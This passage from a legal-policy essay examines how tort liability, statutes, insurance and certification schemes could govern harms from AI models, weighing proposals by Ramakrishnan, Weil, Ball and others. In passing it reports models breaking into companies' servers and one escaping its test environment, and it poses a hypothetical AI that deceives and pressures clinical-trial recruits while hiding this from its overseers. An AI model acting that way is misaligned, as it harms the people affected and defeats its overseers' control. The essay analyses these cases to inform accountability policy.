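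Judge Conway wrote that the companies had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", as Futurism reported. The title of Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) makes the ruling sound more final than it was, because Conway found only that the companies hadn't made their case yet. She also let Character Technologies invoke its users' First Amendment rights, which could be a stronger argument because people have a right to receive information whoever or whatever produces it.

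Free speech isn't a complete defense even for human authors. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals, and no AI developer is likely to concede that. Plaintiffs will probably do better attacking features such as weak age checks than attacking what the chatbot said. In October 2026 the widow of a man killed at Florida State University told the court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment to shield its conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

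Section 230, a provision of a 1996 federal law, also protects websites by barring courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on a social network, the victim can sue the user but generally not the network.

A chatbot writes its own answers, so a developer can't easily say that someone else provided them. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated content, but his remark wasn't a ruling. Character Technologies didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss the Garcia case, so her decision doesn't settle whether the law protects a chatbot's answers. The defense looks stronger when a chatbot only quotes a web page, or when a website hosts a model that somebody else uploaded.

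### Two gaps in negligence law

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to the alternatives but thinks judges need to fix two gaps in it. He calls the first the "remedial black-hole problem". Negligence law imposes a duty to avoid causing financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Suppose a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. A human salesperson who did this would have committed fraud, and the employer might have to pay. But the AI agent can't legally commit fraud, and the developer had no duty to protect the customer from losing money, so the customer may get nothing. A child who suffers severe distress after a chatbot talks to them sexually could also get nothing.

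He would fix this by giving developers a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, such as fraud, blackmail or hacking. The injured person would still have to prove that the developer had been careless, so this isn't strict liability. Courts could also extend the duty to models that clearly violate what consumers or the public expect of a safe model.

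The proposal would help with cases like the break-in at Hugging Face. Under existing law, OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to prevent Hugging Face's losses because they were mostly financial. The proposed rule would make that argument much weaker, because a person who broke into Hugging Face's servers would have committed a crime. Courts would have to apply the duty to models that escape from a test as well as to models that a company releases.

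The second gap is the difficulty of proving breach. When a chatbot urges a child to commit suicide, something has obviously gone wrong, but the family still has to show what the developer did carelessly. Ramakrishnan expects that most such families could find enough evidence. But finding it takes experts, company documents and years of litigation, and a family that can't afford this may settle for less or never sue.

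Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine", under which a plaintiff who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury with no other evidence that the developer had been careless. The jury could then decide for either side. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Negligence law already lets some accidents count as evidence of carelessness. In an English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. The court let him win without showing who had been careless, because barrels don't usually fall out of windows if people take care.

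Judges would need to define "malfunction." It could mean behavior that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, behavior that violates clear public expectations, or behavior that the developer meant to prevent. By any of these definitions, a chatbot that encourages a child's suicide has malfunctioned, but one that answers a chemistry question from someone who turns out to be a poisoner probably hasn't.

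One weakness is that a single awful conversation with a chatbot is weaker evidence of carelessness than a falling flour barrel. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will sometimes behave terribly even if its developer has taken every reasonable precaution, because nobody knows how to prevent every failure. The milder version of the doctrine allows for this, since the developer can show the jury its tests and safeguards. The stronger version would come close to strict liability whenever the evidence was unclear.

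### Statutes that change who pays

Legislatures have started to change these rules. California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create any new liability. If a developer's model carries out a break-in, the developer can't escape liability by saying that the model acted on its own, but it can still argue that it took reasonable care or that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

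Another California law, SB 243, lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, which are designed for social or emotional relationships. Lawmakers in Michigan and Florida have proposed similar rights for minors. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue AI developers under products liability. It would largely settle whether a model is a product, at least for claims under the act.

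Other proposals would protect developers. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would shield them from some lawsuits when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their AI to serve a client. In return, they would have to publish technical information about the model, and they would get no protection for reckless or willful misconduct. A doctor who relied on a faulty answer would still be responsible to the patient. This arrangement makes sense if the doctor can check the answer, but much less sense if checking it takes knowledge of the disease that the doctor lacks. Ball's plan for private oversight bodies would also give participating developers some protection from lawsuits.

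The European Union has gone furthest in treating software as a product. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly covers software, including AI. Under the directive, a company must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the company was careful. Harm includes death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological injury, and damage to private property or data.

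The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage in normal use, the court must presume a defect unless the company proves otherwise. Ramakrishnan would like American judges to do something similar under negligence law.

But the directive has limits. Its preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so a developer could argue that a harmful answer is only information, much as defendants do in the United States. Free and open-source software is exempt if the developer supplies it outside a commercial activity, though this exemption may not cover a company that publishes weights to attract business. A company isn't liable for a product that it never put on the market or into service, so the directive probably doesn't cover a model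 that escapes during testing. The directive also allows only individuals, not businesses, to claim compensation.

The European Commission proposed a companion law for fault-based claims, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped injured people get evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. A European business whose servers a model breaks into therefore has to rely on whichever country's ordinary liability law applies.

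## Can tort law do the work of regulation?

Tort law works best when a victim can identify the company that caused an injury and the company can afford to pay. It is weakest against catastrophes, since no developer could pay for the damage, and it can discourage developers from looking for catastrophic risks. Most scholars in this debate want both liability and regulation, but they disagree about which to rely on more.

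### What liability does well

Negligence law covers new kinds of harm from the start, whereas a legislature has to think of a danger before it can write a rule about it. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that a court judges each accident on its own facts, while a regulator has to keep its rules up to date with the technology. They also think that many courts in many states are harder for an industry to capture than one agency.

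Liability also gives developers a reason to use what they know. A company that expects to pay for harm will look for the cheapest way to prevent it, even one that no official has thought of. Weil (2024) builds on this point in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, describing the danger from frontier models as an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the company that creates it. The textbook remedy is to make the company pay.

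Lawsuits can also bring out evidence, because each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google release. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly, and its internal records should show who is right. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that private suits have helped start car recalls and that companies often fear the bad publicity more than the damages. But most suits settle, often on confidential terms, so the public may learn little.

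Despite these advantages, van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law a secondary role. It would fill the gap until regulation arrives and then support it. For example, courts treat a breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence. Weil replies that agencies understand frontier AI less well than developers do, so some of their rules will be too strict and others too lax. He adds that nobody can yet write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable model safe. These are strong objections to detailed technical rules, but weaker objections to requiring developers to test for a danger and let outsiders check the results.

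### A $1 trillion risk at a $100 billion company

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 0.1 percent risk each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year.

The company can't pay more than it has, so its expected liability is only

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million a year.

Now suppose a precaution that costs $500 million a year would remove the risk. Society would benefit, because the precaution would avoid $1 billion in expected harm. But it would save the company only $100 million, so the company has no financial reason to take it. The company also has no financial reason to care whether the disaster would cost $1 trillion or $5 trillion, because either would bankrupt it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about an AI system that kills a million people.

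Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law handles this problem better than strict liability, because a developer that takes enough care may owe nothing. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programs. The last two columns follow from his figures.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Expected liability under strict liability |
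|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic one because it has the lowest total cost to the developer: $60 million, compared with $75 million for the advanced program and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

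Under negligence, the developer would switch to the advanced program if a jury would accept it as reasonable care, because that program would then cost only $50 million. But if the jury would accept only the comprehensive program, the developer would have to spend $200 million to escape liability, and the basic program would still be cheaper at $60 million. Negligence therefore improves the incentive, as Ramakrishnan claims, but on his numbers it doesn't improve it enough. He attributes the remaining problem to legal costs, uncertainty and mistaken verdicts, but in this example it would remain even if courts never made a mistake.

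### Weil's plan to charge for near misses

Weil accepts that ordinary damages can't deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer. He proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. The court would add punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, to account for the catastrophe that could have happened.

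He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion.

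Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

Existing law makes such an award very difficult. Courts usually require malice or recklessness, which Weil admits would be hard to prove in most AI cases. They also resist punitive damages that far exceed the compensation, and in this example they are 200 times as large. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that the Constitution will rarely allow a multiple of ten or more. State courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, as Weil proposes, but they can't override a constitutional limit.

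The award also depends on the chance of a catastrophe, which is as hard to estimate here as in an ordinary negligence case. Weil answers that regulators have to estimate the same risk, at least implicitly, and that a jury is better informed because it has seen how the system failed. This is a good reply to the claim that regulation avoids the problem. Still, an official who requires developers to seal off their hacking tests only has to judge that the precaution is worth its cost, while a jury would have to put a number on the risk.

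Near misses also have to happen before anyone can sue over them. If there were only a one in ten chance of a small failure in the clinical trial, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. Weil concedes that his plan works badly if near misses are unlikely, though he sees no strong reason to think they are. The break-ins of 2026 suggest he is right about hacking, but there might be no warning before a model helps someone make a pathogen.

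### Would strict liability make developers safer?

Weil also wants strict liability for the harm itself. He argues in a July 2026 manuscript, which Ramakrishnan discusses, that negligence law has "no purchase" when a model fails in a way that scientists can't yet predict or prevent, because the developer didn't neglect any available precaution.

Ramakrishnan replies that it can be careless to release a model at all if it carries a large risk that nobody knows how to remove. Pennsylvania's highest court took this view of medicines in 2014, when it held that a company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. A jury would probably treat that argument as a reason the developer should not have released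 the model.

Ramakrishnan has the better legal argument here, but Weil has a good point that strict liability rewards a company for inventing new safeguards. A jury can rarely find a company negligent for failing to invent one.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about how to account for models' benefits to people who don't pay for them. Weil would reward developers for those benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes, and still make them pay for all the harm their models cause. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy wouldn't stop developers from withholding useful answers that they fear people will misuse. Only a subsidy for particular answers would do that, and it is hard to see how a government could run one.

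Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that broad strict liability would make the public pay twice to insure the same injuries. Many injured people already have health insurance, and developers would buy their own coverage and pass on the cost in their prices. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply negligence, products liability, strict liability or a special statute, depending on the harm and the setting.

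### Does the fear of lawsuits discourage safety research?

If a developer finds a danger while testing its model, releases the model anyway, and someone gets hurt, the test results are evidence that it knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. A developer that never ran the test leaves less evidence for a victim's lawyer to find. Makers of cars and chemicals have the same incentive not to test, but regulators can require them to test their products or report dangers. Ramakrishnan considers the problem especially serious in AI because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks.

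The same fear can affect how a company releases a model. If a hacker uses a closed model, the developer's logs may show it, but if the hacker downloads an open-weight model, the victim may never be able to prove which model was involved. Developers may therefore face fewer successful suits over open-weight releases, even though these are riskier. Negligence law partly offsets this because a jury can blame a developer for releasing the weights without a good reason.

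Kierans and colleagues argue instead that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. They draw on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. A company can use good records to show that it took care. But regulators require extensive records in nuclear energy and aviation, so those industries provide little evidence of what companies would record voluntarily.

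The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic told two organizations about break-ins they hadn't noticed, which gave those organizations grounds for a possible suit, while OpenAI said nothing about the wiki episode for weeks. Neither case shows how much the fear of lawsuits affected the company's decision.

Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that legislatures could require developers to investigate and document risks, and make doing so count as evidence of reasonable care. This would probably help a lot, but a duty to investigate is itself a form of regulation.

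### A company with nothing left to lose

Liability can even make a developer more reckless. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has caused a disaster and expects a court to order it to pay $150 billion in two years. It will go bankrupt if it carries on carefully, but rushing out a much more powerful model would give it a 20 percent chance of earning another $100 billion, enough to pay the damages and keep $50 billion. If the gamble fails, the owners lose no more than they would have lost anyway, even if the new model causes a second disaster.

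Economists call this gambling for resurrection. Ramakrishnan worries about it because developers are already racing to build superhuman AI, and one in financial trouble might race faster. He thinks negligence law reduces the temptation somewhat, since the company could still win its case and new recklessness could turn the jury against it. Creditors and courts might also step in. This argument against relying on tort law is the most speculative, because no leading developer has yet been in that position.

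### Slow cases and harms nobody can trace

A tort case can take years or decades to reach a final judgment, and most viable claims settle first, so courts produce few precedents. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the threat of a long lawsuit can make companies careful. But it does so only if they recognize the danger, and the first developer to release a model may be the one that most underestimates its risks.

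Victims can also find it hard to prove their case. If a thief uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never find out that AI was involved. A victim who does know still has to prove causation. If the developer skipped a safety test, for example, the victim must show that the test would have led the developer to fix or withhold the model. Ramakrishnan expects courts to be flexible about this, as they are when a company fails to warn of a danger. In those cases, many courts presume that the victim would have followed the warning. This flexibility would help only victims who know which model was involved.

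Lawsuits can't address some harms. Election interference may affect millions of voters without injuring any of them in a way a court can compensate. Weil gives the example of Meta publishing a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, after which OpenAI rushes to release something dangerous. Nobody could plausibly hold Meta liable for that, and Weil accepts that open releases may need some direct regulation.

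Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. Ball reports that victims receive about half of the money that tort cases pay out, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal program for vaccine injuries.

Frazier (2025), in *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, adds that judges without technical expertise could shape AI in ways they don't intend, and that developers could face different rules in every state. A Rhode Island bill, for instance, would have made developers pay for some injuries to people who weren't using the model, even if the developer had been very careful. Frazier wants Congress to keep the rules from varying by state. Weil (2025) replied in *The Case for AI Liability* that the ten-year ban on state AI rules then before Congress would replace emerging forms of accountability with a "regulatory vacuum". He was right about that ban, because it offered no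 federal safety rules in their place.

### Could insurers act as the regulators?

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. A developer could release its model only if it found an insurer or raised enough money to cover the risk itself. He admits this is partly regulation.

Insurance would help with the insolvency problem because the company would pay for the risk every year. If the developer in the $1 trillion example had to insure the whole amount, a fair premium would be at least $1 billion a year. The $500 million precaution would then pay for itself, provided the insurer noticed it and lowered the premium. But insurers usually cap coverage, and no insurer is likely to promise one customer $1 trillion.

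Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's expert group that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company that can't lose a lawsuit has little to insure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that the scope of liability limits how much insurers can regulate, and that liability without fault generally helps them regulate.

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers would make AI safer, because a similar plan failed in cybersecurity. After California began requiring companies to report data breaches, customers sued and companies bought insurance. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the cyber insurance market grow. The hope was that insurers would learn from their claims which defenses worked and give discounts to companies that used them.

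Instead, most insurers set premiums according to a company's revenue and industry. They relied on questionnaires, which might show that a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so well. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took them by surprise, and they doubled or tripled many premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, add that the lawyers insurers supplied after an attack sometimes didn't want anyone to record which safeguards had been missing, in case the other side used the record in court. This kept insurers from learning from those attacks.

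However, Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries about cyberattacks with making multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, standard practice. An insurer could also send engineers to each of a handful of frontier developers, which it couldn't afford to do for thousands of ordinary businesses. But with so few customers and no past catastrophes, it would have almost no data for setting a price.

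Established insurers have been moving away from AI coverage, according to Tech Policy Press. A reply to Schwarcz and Wolff published by the Institute for Law & AI lists start-ups that hope to fill the gap, including Armilla AI, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs the reply's author.

Schwarcz and Wolff concede that regulators would face many of the same difficulties as insurers. They propose starting with mandatory reporting, audits and tests, and they praised SB 53 for focusing on reporting. But the law defines an incident narrowly, which limits how much data it can produce. Officials read the definition as excluding the Hugging Face break-in.

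### Ball's trade of certification for protection

Ball would keep tort law for many purposes but largely remove it where a customer misuses a model. His plan works like this:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
2. A developer may choose one of these bodies, which sets safety and security standards and audits the developer every year.
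3. A certified developer is immune from tort suits over other people's misuse of its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
4. If a body ignores violations, the commission can revoke its license, and all the developers it certified lose their immunity.

The last rule is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body, because each developer would depend on the good behavior of the others.

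Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. A swindler's victim can't sue the phone company just because the swindler used a phone, and people will use AI in even more ways. He also expects lawyers to sue the richest company involved rather than the most responsible one. He fears that a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by months while it competes with China.

The comparison with telephones has a weakness, because a phone company doesn't listen to calls or help write the swindler's script, whereas a chatbot writes the script and its developer can train it to refuse. Immunity would also leave some victims without compensation. The woman with kidney damage in the poisoning example would have to prove gross negligence, even though the developer knew its filter was easy to get around. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this kind of immunity gives companies little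 reason to do more than the standard requires, which could stop safety practices from improving while they are still primitive. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a license if that would immediately expose several careful companies to lawsuits.

As a compromise, Ball suggests that the immunity could end above $500 million in property damage, or that the law could presume a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. The second option would answer much of the criticism, though he thinks fewer companies might join. The immunity he proposes also doesn't cover a company's own use of its models, so a victim of an escape like the one at OpenAI could still sue.

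### Why Ramakrishnan changed his mind

In a September 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article headlined "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", Ramakrishnan argued that detailed regulation might be premature because researchers understood little about AI safety and highly dangerous abilities hadn't yet emerged. By 2026 he had concluded that regulation before harm occurs was "urgently required". He explains in a footnote that understanding is still poor, but "highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging".

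The change was less of a reversal than the headline suggests. Four months before the newspaper article, he and his co-authors had written that they would probably prefer regulation to tort law if they had to choose. His view of the timing changed. His 2026 paper cites a June report from OpenAI that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and the model that escaped from its test environment in July.

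To address his old worry that regulators don't know which rules would work, he now asks mainly for investigation. Developers would have a legal duty to look for risks and reduce them, and officials or independent experts would have the power to check that they do so competently. Nobody would need to know in advance what makes a model safe. He would keep tort law as a backstop in case the industry captures the regulator or the regulator lacks expertise.

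Before reaching this conclusion, Ramakrishnan considers four ways in which legislatures could repair liability itself:

- A developer that loses a tort case would pay extra damages if it hadn't found and disclosed the harm, or hadn't made a reasonable effort to.
- It would also pay extra if it hadn't regularly hired competent, independent experts to investigate that kind of risk.
- After certain catastrophes, its directors and officers would be personally liable if the company hadn't hired such experts.
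- The company would owe penalties or extra damages, and its leaders could be personally liable, if a catastrophe happened after it left out a precaution that a comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented it.

The first two repairs would give developers a reason to investigate, but only if victims sue and win. If a company hides a break-in that the victim hasn't noticed, it may never be sued. Extra damages also wouldn't deter a company that is already bankrupt. Personal liability is more promising because executives would still have their own money to lose, although insurance for directors and officers could weaken the effect. The fourth repair would make one careful company's safeguard a standard for its rivals, but it wouldn't help if every developer left out the same precaution.

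Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes could fully counteract the incentives that liability creates. A regulator can penalize a missing precaution every year, without waiting for a disaster. The developer in the $1 trillion example would save $400 million a year by skipping the $500 million precaution, after subtracting $100 million in expected liability. An expected penalty above $400 million a year or a credible threat to block its next release would change its decision, but California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not.
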